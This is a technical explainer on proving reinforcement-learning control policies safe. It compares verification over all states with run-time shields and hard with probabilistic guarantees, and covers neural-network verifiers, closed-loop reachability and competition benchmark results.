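# Verifying a Reinforcement Learning Policy over All States versus Safeguarding It at Run Time: Hard and Probabilistic Guarantees

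## Learned policies and what a safety guarantee says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a car, a drone or a video game character. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually settles on a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at the numbers what the network will do in a situation that never came up in training. A wrong action could kill someone if the policy is driving a car, so much research now goes into proving that a learned policy will avoid particular kinds of harm.

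There are two main ways to get such a proof. Engineers can analyse the finished policy over every state it may encounter before anyone uses it, which is called policy verification. Or they can leave the policy unproven and add a safeguard, a component that checks each action while the system runs and changes any that are unacceptable. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field this way. They note that either approach can give a hard guarantee, under which no violation is possible in the model, or a probabilistic one, under which violations are rare. They also think safeguarding is better suited to changing environments. Whether they are right depends on what each kind of guarantee covers.

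### The car and the closed loop

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Jin and colleagues give, it has a set of states S, a set of actions A(s) available in each state s, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for that transition. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the system got there. A policy π may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each available action. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected value of

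r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A car that approaches a stationary obstacle is a favourite small example in this literature. Its state is a pair of numbers, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, update the pair every Δt = 0.05 seconds:

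d′ = d − v·Δt

v′ = v − a·Δt

Here a is the deceleration that results from the policy's braking command, and the speed never drops below zero. A collision means d ≤ 0, so the states with d ≤ 0 are unsafe. The safety specification, the formal statement of what must not happen, is that the system never enters these states. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same two state variables and the same requirement.

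Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Under constant braking b, a car needs v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 40 metres. The step-by-step equations hold the speed fixed within each step, which adds half a metre. So a car that is 41 metres away and brakes fully at once stops half a metre short of the obstacle. If it coasts for one step first, it reaches the state d = 40, v = 20, where it has not yet collided but no later action can prevent a collision. Any useful definition of a safe action must therefore account for later steps as well as the next one.

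The car also faces disturbances, which are influences the policy does not control. On a wet road, full braking might decelerate the car at anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s². At 4 m/s² the same car needs 50.5 metres to stop, and an engineer who wants it to be safe across that whole range has to use this longer distance.

A policy and its environment form a closed loop, in which each action affects the next state and that state determines the next action. Checking an image classifier is a different problem because its answers do not affect the next image. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a violation, because small errors compound over a long run. For example, a braking policy that is slightly late at each step keeps producing states a little closer to the obstacle,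 and may reach states that training hardly covered.

### Why penalties and good test results guarantee nothing

Subtracting a large amount of reward for every crash still leaves some risk of a crash acceptable, because training maximises expected reward. Suppose arriving sooner adds 1 unit and a crash subtracts 1,000. A policy that arrives sooner and adds less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash then scores higher than the careful policy, so training that works perfectly will select it. A larger penalty lowers the acceptable risk but does not eliminate it. Discounting raises the acceptable risk. With γ = 0.99, a crash 300 steps away (15 seconds, for the car) counts for about 5% of its nominal penalty, so the acceptable risk in this example rises to about one in fifty.

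*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated delivery drone trained in a grid of buildings, with a 5% chance that the wind would push it off course and a penalty for collisions. The drone still learned the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, at a relatively high risk of hitting one. Real training is also imperfect. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) notes that a hand-written reward may omit details that matter for safety, and that even under a correct reward, learned policies do badly in states unlike those they were trained on.

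Testing catches some of this, but it can miss a lot. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained networks to drive behind another car on a simulated one-lane highway. Their first network performed flawlessly in the simulator where it was trained. When they made the front car brake hard and limited the learned car to the weakest braking that its specification allowed, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The simulated traffic had almost never braked hard during training, so the network had never needed to learn how to respond.

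Prebet and colleagues retrained with emergency braking as a regular event, and the second network completed 1,000 test runs without a crash, including runs with a braking front car. Verifying this network took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 input regions in which it violated the safety condition. Using one representative input per region, they produced 4,852 actual crashes in the ordinary simulation and 8,713 with a braking front car. (In 181 and 40 of these, respectively, even full braking ended in a crash, which they traced to the simulator's coarse time steps.) The test runs had missed most of these failures because they drew their starting situations from a distribution that rarely or never produced the situations in which the failures occurred.

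### What verification returns and what a safeguard returns

Policy verification takes a fixed, trained policy, a set of starting states or inputs, and a safety specification. To check behaviour over time, it also needs a model of the environment that includes the allowed disturbances. Checking single decisions does not require this model. For example, whether a braking network ever chooses to accelerate when d is below 10 metres depends only on the network. The analysis runs once, after training and before use. If it succeeds, it produces a proof that covers the whole set. If it finds a violation, it produces a counterexample, a concrete state from which the policy violates the specification. Some tools then map all such states.

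Often verification neither proves a policy safe nor finds a failure. Most methods compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and possibly some that it cannot. If this set contains no unsafe states, the system is proved safe. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them. Cai, Fan and Bak had this problem with a braking car whose network receives camera-like images. They divided all distances up to 60 metres and all speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells. For one network, 3,868 cells stayed undecided because no simulation starting there had crashed, but no proof had succeeded either. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used a tighter method to settle 1,116 of these cells, leaving 2,752 undecided.

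At every step while the system runs, a safeguard takes the current state and the action the policy proposes, and returns either that action or a substitute. It can also do this during training. In a variant that Koenighofer and colleagues describe, the safeguard instead gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. Much of the work happens beforehand, because someone has to supply a model and a specification and work out from them which actions are acceptable. A safeguard built this way from a formal model and specification, usually with discrete states, is called a shield.

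The guarantee from a run-time safeguard applies to the policy and the safeguard together, not to the policy alone. It still holds if an engineer swaps in a different policy, even a worse one. Verification applies to one specific policy, so any retraining, however slight, produces a new policy and voids the old proof.

The two approaches are closer relatives than this makes them sound, because they can share one safety condition. For the car, let C(s, a) mean "after one step of action a in state s, the car can still stop in time". Verification has to establish

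C(s, π(s)) for every state s from which the car can still stop.

A safeguard only has to evaluate C(sₜ, aₜ) for the current state and proposed action, and brake if the condition fails. For their highway, Prebet and colleagues proved by logical deduction that any controller that respects a certain condition never hits the car ahead. They then used the same condition both to search their networks for violations and as a run-time check. The network that had crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs had no crashes with the check in place. So a policy that fails verification may still be usable under a safeguard, provided an acceptable substitute action exists whenever one is needed.

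### The forms of guarantee

To write a hard guarantee down, let the next state be a function of the present state, the action and a disturbance: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ). Here aₜ is the action that the system actually executes, after any correction by a safeguard. Let S₀ be the set of allowed starting states, W the set of allowed disturbances, U the unsafe states and H the number of steps covered. The guarantee is then

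for every s₀ in S₀, every w₀, w₁, … in W, and every t ≤ H: sₜ is not in U.

The guarantee contains no probabilities. It represents the wet road only as a range, 4 to 5 m/s², and holds however often the bad end of that range occurs. The sets and H define all its limits. In one standard problem that Akinwande and colleagues solve, a car with automatic cruise control follows another car that brakes. The proof covers 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, so it holds for five seconds from a narrow band of starting positions and speeds. The deduction by Prebet and colleagues holds for a trip of any length. Both proofs hold only as far as the model includes what the real car and road can do.

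A probabilistic guarantee puts a ceiling on the chance of a violation:

P(sₜ is in U for some t ≤ H) ≤ ε.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this requirement a joint chance constraint, "joint" because it covers all the steps of a run at once. Computing the left-hand side requires the probabilities in the model, and for some hazards a probabilistic description is the only sensible one. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) treats a braking car whose camera software sometimes fails to detect the obstacle. The car brakes only when the software detects the obstacle, and the chance of detection rises as the car gets closer and depends on whether the last few attempts succeeded. A worst-case analysis would have to allow for a camera that misses the obstacle every time, in which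 case no policy is safe.

A probabilistic guarantee may bound the risk from each starting state separately, or only the average risk over a distribution of starting states. If one start in 500 leads to a certain crash and all the others are perfectly safe, the average risk is 0.2%. A guarantee of "at most 1%" on the average is then true, even though a driver who begins in an unsafe state is certain to crash.

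Wachi and colleagues also list constraints that must hold "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Guarantees of this kind depend on the model's probabilities, although they resemble hard guarantees. In a finite MDP over finitely many steps, the two kinds of guarantee are equivalent if the hard analysis allows exactly the transitions that have positive probability. If the model gives probability zero to an event that can happen, the almost-sure guarantee does not cover that event.

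Usually nobody knows the probabilities exactly, and engineers estimate the risk from sampled runs. The guarantee then takes on a second layer. Write p for the true, unknown probability of a violation during a run. The claim becomes

with confidence at least 1 − β: p ≤ ε.

ε limits how often the policy fails, and β limits how often the procedure, repeated with fresh samples, would produce a false bound. For example, the second highway network completed a thousand runs without a crash. If p were 0.3% or more, a thousand independent runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0496. The runs therefore support the claim that p is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, for starting situations drawn in the same way as in the test. This guarantee is compatible with the 11,059 bad regions.

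Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a bound of this type during training. One of their constraints requires the robot to stay collision-free through a whole episode with at least a prescribed probability. They estimate that probability from simulated runs before each policy update, and they prove a limit on how far the updated policies can stray from the constraint. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the margin of error but only with the logarithm of 1/β, where β is the chance that the guarantee fails for a single update. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many runs, while reducing β takes relatively few more. Over K updates, the chance that the guarantee fails at least once can reach Kβ, so a β of 0.0001 leaves only 90% confidence after 1,000 updates.

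### Risk per step and risk per run

Risk accumulates over the steps of a run as well. Suppose a guarantee limits the chance of a violation to 0.001 at each step. That sounds strict. If the true risk is 0.001 and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

For the car, with 20 steps to the second, 1,000 steps are 50 seconds of driving.

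The answer depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the violations all fall in the same few runs (one car in a thousand has a broken sensor from start to finish), the risk for the whole run stays at 0.001, but it reaches 1 if no two violations fall in the same run. With or without independence, the chance of any violation in a run is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, which is the sum of the per-step risks. Wachi and colleagues cite this inequality as a standard way of making joint constraints tractable. A designer who wants at most a 1% risk over 1,000 steps can therefore require a risk of at most 0.00001 at each step. For an hour of driving, 72,000 steps, the same 1% requires a per-step risk of about one in seven million.

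The inequality can be very loose. If a policy has a 1% chance of entering the unsafe set and then stays there for 100 steps, its expected count of unsafe steps is 1, so the bound on the chance of a violation is 100% when the true chance is 1%. Many reinforcement-learning methods constrain such an expected total because it has the same mathematical form as the reward. As Mestres and colleagues stress, constraining this total is not equivalent to limiting the probability of a collision, although a strict enough limit on the total can imply a limit on that probability.

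Koenighofer and colleagues observe that an event with a very low probability at any given time will eventually happen with probability one. If the risk at each step never falls below some positive number, no upper limit below 100% on the total risk can hold over an unlimited run. Probabilistic guarantees for such systems therefore come with a horizon, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery, and figures cannot be compared unless their horizons are stated.

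### Either approach, either kind of guarantee

Verification and run-time safeguarding can each give either a hard or a probabilistic guarantee. The following table shows one method for each combination.

| | Hard guarantee | Probabilistic guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Before use (policy verification) | Reachability analysis: compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach, and check that it misses the unsafe states | Scenario optimisation: draw a finite number of random situations, solve the problem for those, and bound the chance that a new situation breaks the specification, with confidence 1 − β |
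| At run time (safeguard) | Shield from a two-player game: treat the environment as an opponent, and permit only actions after which the system can stay safe whatever the opponent does | Probabilistic shield: permit an action only if, with the safest possible behaviour afterwards, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε |

Akinwande and colleagues use reachability analysis, and Jin and colleagues name scenario optimisation as a way to verify policies in environments that change. Koenighofer and colleagues describe both absolute and probabilistic shields, which in their account differ mainly in the model of the environment. For a drone, the absolute shield uses a model that lists everything the wind and other aircraft might do, and its guarantee holds if the calculation finds any permitted actions. The probabilistic shield adds probabilities to that list and gives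 a risk figure instead. Koenighofer and colleagues expect the absolute shield to be unrealistic in many real settings, since a drone may have no way to rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough.

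## Proving that a neural network never picks an unsafe action in a region of states

The simplest property to verify about a policy is that it never chooses a particular action in a set of states where that action would be unsafe. Engineers specify the action and the states, and a program checks whether the network ever chooses that action there. The property concerns single decisions, so the check needs no model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification and consider its tools the most mature in the field.

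The problem has three parts: a trained network f, a set X of inputs, and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy is safe on X if

no x in X has f(x) in Y.

Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The network receives the lidar readings and some information about the goal, and outputs three scores: y₀ for going forward, y₁ for left and y₂ for right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. It must not go forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, so X contains the readings for such an obstacle, plus all readings that differ from these by at most a fixed amount in each number, to allow for sensor noise. Y contains every output in which y₀ is at least as large as both y₁ and y₂.

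X is a box with one dimension for each network input. It contains infinitely many points, so no finite set of tests can cover them all.

Many learned policies are stochastic and usually give every action a probability above zero, so no action can be ruled out. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, had this problem with two policies, one for video streaming and one for scheduling computer jobs. They trained variants that always take the highest-scoring action, and their results apply to those variants.

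### Searching for a counterexample

One way to settle the question is to search for an input in X that produces an output in Y. Most verification tools can do this for networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs relu(z) = max(0, z), so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z.

If every neuron's state is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to a linear function. Linear programming, a fast standard method, can then check whether any input in X produces those states and an output in Y. A solver could in principle check every combination of states this way. Any solution is a counterexample, such as a set of lidar readings at which the robot drives into the obstacle. If no combination has a solution, the network is safe on X. Practical solvers avoid checking most combinations individually by ruling out large groups at once.

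Eliyahu and colleagues used a solver of this kind on Aurora, a small learned policy that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They asked whether Aurora always slows down when at least half of its packets fail to arrive and delays are near their minimum. Within seconds the solver found a history of heavy losses after which Aurora kept its rate unchanged. (They had replaced Aurora's original neurons with ReLU neurons and retrained it, because their solver could not handle the originals.)

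### Bounding all the outputs at once

Bound propagation passes the whole region X through the network layer by layer and computes R, an over-approximation of the set of possible outputs. If R does not overlap the set of forbidden outputs Y, the network is safe on X. If R lies entirely inside Y, every input in X produces a forbidden output. If R overlaps Y only partly, the result is inconclusive.

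A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how this happens:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2.

The crudest kind of bound propagation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity:

relu(x) lies in [0, 2]

x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so relu(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]

y lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]

The true range is [0, 1], because y rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. The interval bounds are too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. For y to equal −1, the first neuron would have to output 0, which requires x = 0, while the second outputs 1, which requires x = 2. If outputs with y ≥ 1.5 are forbidden, the network is safe, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it.

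Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Here x is never negative, so relu(x) is just x. The second neuron's output is a bent line, which lies between two straight ones: for every x in [0, 2], relu(x − 1) is at least x − 1 and at most x/2. It follows that

y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0

y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1

This gives the exact range. The bound relu(x − 1) ≥ 0 is also valid, but it only yields y ≤ x ≤ 2, which is no better than the interval bound. The choice of lines matters enough that tools optimise it automatically. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent. In networks with many layers, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up, and even optimised bounds are often too loose.

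### Branch and bound

When the bounds are inconclusive, a tool can split the problem and try again on each part. The small network can be split at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. For x in [0, 1], that neuron is off, so y = x and the range is [0, 1]. For x in [1, 2], both neurons are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The combined range is exactly [0, 1], so no output reaches 1.5.

The split works so well because the network is linear on each half and the two x terms cancel. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation, so it would still give [0, 2] for the right half. It could finish the proof if the right half were split further. On a piece of width w inside [1, 2], its bounds are [1 − w, 1 + w], so cutting the right half into three equal pieces brings the upper bound on each piece below 1.5.

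Branch and bound repeats this procedure as often as necessary. The tool sets aside each part whose bounds lie outside Y, stops if it finds a real counterexample, and splits the remaining parts further. It can split the range of an input, or it can split a neuron's behaviour by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Splitting inputs is practical only when there are few of them. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes, and a small colour image has about 3,000 inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describes PyRAT, a tool that splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

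### Soundness, completeness and the worst case

A verifier is sound if it never declares a network safe when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, as the interval [−1, 2] showed. Splitting on whether each neuron is on or off can make it complete for ReLU networks, because there are finitely many combinations and each leaves a linear problem that a computer can solve exactly.

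Verification may take a very long time. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to check, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. There is strong reason to doubt that any algorithm can avoid most of them on every network, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every verification problem would also give a fast method for a large family of famously difficult problems, none of which has a known fast method.

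For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Edoardo Manino turned logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each formula is made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. One way to build such a network is to write true as 1 and false as 0, and represent the clause above with the neuron relu(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Subtracting all the clause neurons from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only when every clause holds. Values between 0 and 1, such as a = 0.5, must be excluded. The expression relu(a) − relu(2a − 1) can detect them because it is positive between 0 and 1 and zero at both ends. A verifier that determines whether the network ever outputs 1 on permitted inputs also determines whether some choice of values makes every clause hold.

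The worst-case difficulty of verification is a poor guide to its typical difficulty. Over a small region, most neurons are either always on or always off, so the verifier does not need to split them into separate cases. Another benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but contain more neurons that can switch within the region, which makes them harder to verify.

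### What current tools can prove

The standard test of progress is a set of 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Early attempts to verify these networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the networks. Three tools answered every question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds on most questions.

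The table shows the best result any tool achieved on this benchmark and four others that Ladner and colleagues report. Where the rules set a time limit for a whole benchmark, the table gives the average time allowed per question.

| Benchmark | What the tools check | Parameters per network | Inputs | Time limit | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice to aircraft on a possible collision course | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
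| LinearizeNN | Whether a controller for a taxiing aircraft stays close to a simple linear rule | 203,000 | 4 | 15 minutes | 60 of 60 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for simulated control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | about 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | just under 30 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Whether small pixel changes alter an image's label | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

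Current tools can settle all of these benchmark questions for control policies with a handful of inputs, but on the drone benchmark only two tools solved everything, and the others didn't produce any proofs.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters, and the best tool still proved all 18 properties, though some of them let only a single pixel change. On a benchmark of six much smaller image networks, trained specifically to resist small changes to their inputs, the best tool settled only 38 of 60 questions. That figure understates what tools can normally do, because the designer deliberately included 18 questions that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. Results for low-dimensional controllers do not carry over to a policy that steers directly from camera images, which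 has to be verified over thousands of inputs.

Proofs are also much harder to get than counterexamples. The competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that first searches for counterexamples by following gradients and then tries bound propagation without splitting. In the main part of the competition, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. An engineer who only wants to find faults in a policy may therefore need little more than a basic tool.

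Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on reinforcement-learning policies, using ACAS Xu networks and policies for three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and steering an aircraft back into formation. All are fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions, and the tools check whether sensor noise can change the choice. Many tools took similar amounts of time on ACAS Xu. Their performance differed more on the other tasks, where bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of queries grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled especially well. Scaling matters for policies because a proof about a single obstacle position is of little use, so engineers usually have to check many regions.

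### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers have bugs, so the proofs they produce can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count answers that were wrong or came without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 such answers, α,β-CROWN gave one, and PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none. Vibecheck finished second, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

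These counts can include false proofs, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. That benchmark leaves out most of the cases with known counterexamples, and its designers warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that another program can check.

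Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. If two actions have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the network picks, so a proof about the exact network may not hold for the one on the robot. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by a tiny amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same question could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to be exactly valid, and no longer let a counterexample overturn another tool's proof if its output only nearly violates the property. Engineers can guard against rounding by proving a slightly stronger property than they need, for example that the score for turning left or right always exceeds the score for going forward by a clear margin.

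### What a single-decision proof leaves out

Suppose engineers prove that a braking policy never accelerates when the obstacle is less than 10 metres away. A policy that coasts at 20 m/s until it is 10 metres from the obstacle, and then brakes fully, satisfies this rule but still crashes, because the car needs about 40 metres to stop. The proof covers only the action chosen in each state, so it doesn't rule out a sequence of permitted actions that ends in a crash.

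The engineers could instead require C(s, a), the condition that the car can still stop in time after the action. But someone has to derive this condition from a model of the car and prove that it is sufficient, so single-decision verification still needs a model to write the specification. The cersyve and drone benchmarks include the model in a different way, by building the equations of motion into the network under test. For the drone, these equations are a small neural network trained to approximate its movement, and the proof applies to that approximation.

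The choice of X has a similar limitation. The proof for the lidar robot covers only obstacles that produce readings inside the box. If rain or a dirty sensor pushes the readings outside the box, the robot may drive forward into the obstacle even though the proof is correct.

Some failures emerge only over several decisions. Eliyahu and colleagues examined two consecutive decisions by Aurora and found that, even under excellent network conditions, it could keep lowering its sending rate until it reached the minimum, and then stay there. A single reduction would have been harmless. To find the problem, they had to link copies of the neural network so that each decision influenced the next copy's input. This can take a lot of computation, because t decisions by a network of n neurons raise the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n) combinations. For another property of Aurora, which has only 48 neurons,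 the solver took seconds to check sequences of up to three decisions, took hours for seven or eight, and had no answer for nine after a day.

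## Proving that the policy and its environment stay safe over time

To prove that a policy never causes a crash, engineers have to analyse the network together with a model of what its actions do. The most direct method is closed-loop reachability, which works like a simulation but follows a whole set of states at once. It starts from a set X₀ that contains every allowed starting state, and repeats three steps up to a chosen horizon:

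1. Use bound propagation to bound the actions that the network can choose anywhere in the current set Xₜ.
2. Push Xₜ through the equations of motion with all of those actions and all allowed disturbances, and enclose the result in a new set Xₜ₊₁.
3. Check whether Xₜ₊₁ overlaps the unsafe set.

If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe set, the policy is safe from every state in X₀ up to the horizon. If one does, the result is inconclusive.

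### How the error grows

Suppose a robot rolls towards a mark on the floor. Its state x is the distance to the mark in metres. A wall stands 5 cm beyond the mark, so the states with x ≤ −0.05 are unsafe. At each step the policy moves the robot half of the remaining distance:

x′ = x − u, with u = 0.5x

The robot never passes the mark. If it starts between 0.9 and 1.1 metres away, it is between 0.45 and 0.55 metres away after one step, so the true interval is 0.1 metres wide.

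A tool that bounds u separately from x finds that u lies in [0.45, 0.55], and then has to allow for every combination of x and u:

x′ lies in [0.9 − 0.55, 1.1 − 0.45] = [0.35, 0.65]

This interval is 0.3 metres wide. Its lower end combines a robot 0.9 metres away with an action that the policy only takes at 1.1 metres. An interval of width w leads to actions with a spread of 0.5w, and subtracting one interval from the other adds their widths, so the computed width grows by half at every step. After three steps the computed interval is about [−0.21, 0.46], which includes the wall, so the proof fails. After ten steps it is more than 11 metres wide, while the true interval is 0.2 millimetres wide.

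With several state variables, the shape of the sets causes a further error, called the wrapping effect. Many tools enclose each set in a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. A square that turns by 45 degrees needs a box with twice its area. If a tool turns that box by another 45 degrees and encloses it in a new one, the area doubles again. After eight turns, the final box has 256 times the original area, even though the true square is back where it started.

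### Splitting the set and tracking dependence

A tool can reduce the error by splitting the starting set. For the robot, the halves [0.9, 1.0] and [1.0, 1.1] lead to [0.4, 0.55] and [0.45, 0.6], which together have a width of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Ten pieces reduce the width to 0.12. But each piece still widens by half at every step, so pieces that start ten times narrower reach the original width within six steps. The computation needed for splitting also grows quickly with the number of variables.

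Keeping track of how u depends on x works much better. If the tool substitutes u = 0.5x before it computes any bounds, it gets x′ = 0.5x, which is exact. A real network is not exactly linear, but bound propagation can enclose it between two lines, for example 0.5x − 0.01 ≤ u ≤ 0.5x + 0.01. It follows that

0.5x − 0.01 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x + 0.01

The width after one step is now 0.12. At each later step a width of w becomes 0.5w + 0.02, so the widths shrink towards 0.04 and the computed set stays clear of the wall.

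CLIPPER, Akinwande and colleagues' tool, combines both ideas. It also bounds the equations of motion between linear functions, because they often contain nonlinear terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading. By default it computes a box at each step, which is fast but discards the dependence between steps. Where the boxes are too loose, it bounds the later state directly in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances since. It can also split the set at an intermediate step. In a test on two systems with 96 pieces each, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, and took 15 to 25% longer.

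The network contributed little to the error on the standard test problems. In one controller with 500 neurons, only seven could switch between on and off during CLIPPER's initial pass. CLIPPER can split neurons, but it never did so on these problems because splitting the states always had a larger expected improvement.

### Results on the standard problems

Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 problems from the yearly competition documented in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). They converted the problems to discrete time and ran all the tools on one workstation. The table gives each tool's time in seconds, with a dash where the tool produced no result. In four of the problems the policy violates its requirement, so the requirement cannot be proved and the time shown is for computing the reachable sets.

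| Problem | State variables | Time covered | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 5 s | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | – | 12 | 111 |
| Cart with rotating weight 1 | 4 | 20 s | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 | 984 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 79 | 13 | – | – | 3,941 | 16,348 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 3.5 | – | 20 | 2.4 | – | – |
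| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 865 | 265 | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Pendulum (requirement violated) | 2 | 1 s | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Cart with rotating weight 2 (violated) | 4 | 5 s | 0.3 | 17 | 13 | 0.8 | – | – |
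| Cart with rotating weight 3 (violated) | 4 | 5 s | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – | – |
| Airplane (violated) | 12 | 2 s | 15 | – | 61 | – | – | – |

By Akinwande and colleagues' count, CLIPPER solves ten of the 12 problems and CORA eight. The eight problems where the requirement holds matter more for safety, and of these CLIPPER proved six and CORA five. CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. It represents sets as zonotopes, shapes that can turn with the set, while CLIPPER uses boxes and must split more to make up for the wrapping effect. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify could not handle eight of the problems, mostly because they only accept networks with ReLU neurons.

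The competition itself uses continuous time, so its results are not directly comparable. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The tools could settle almost the same set of problems as they had then. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes after splitting the starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach verified it only after its developers shrank the starting range of six variables from ±0.4 to ±0.004, which leaves one trillionth of the original volume. The networks all have at most 1,000 neurons and at most five hidden layers.

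Most of these networks learned to imitate an existing controller. The ones for navigation and spacecraft docking were trained with reinforcement learning, and they show how much the difficulty of verification can vary. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the navigation policy from standard training, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. An engineer who plans to verify a policy should therefore consider this difference when choosing how to train it. Nobody has verified the docking policy on its full starting set. Its simulated runs look stable, but the sets CORA computes grow very large over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach did verify the policy for half of the original range of starting speeds.

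### What "all states" covers

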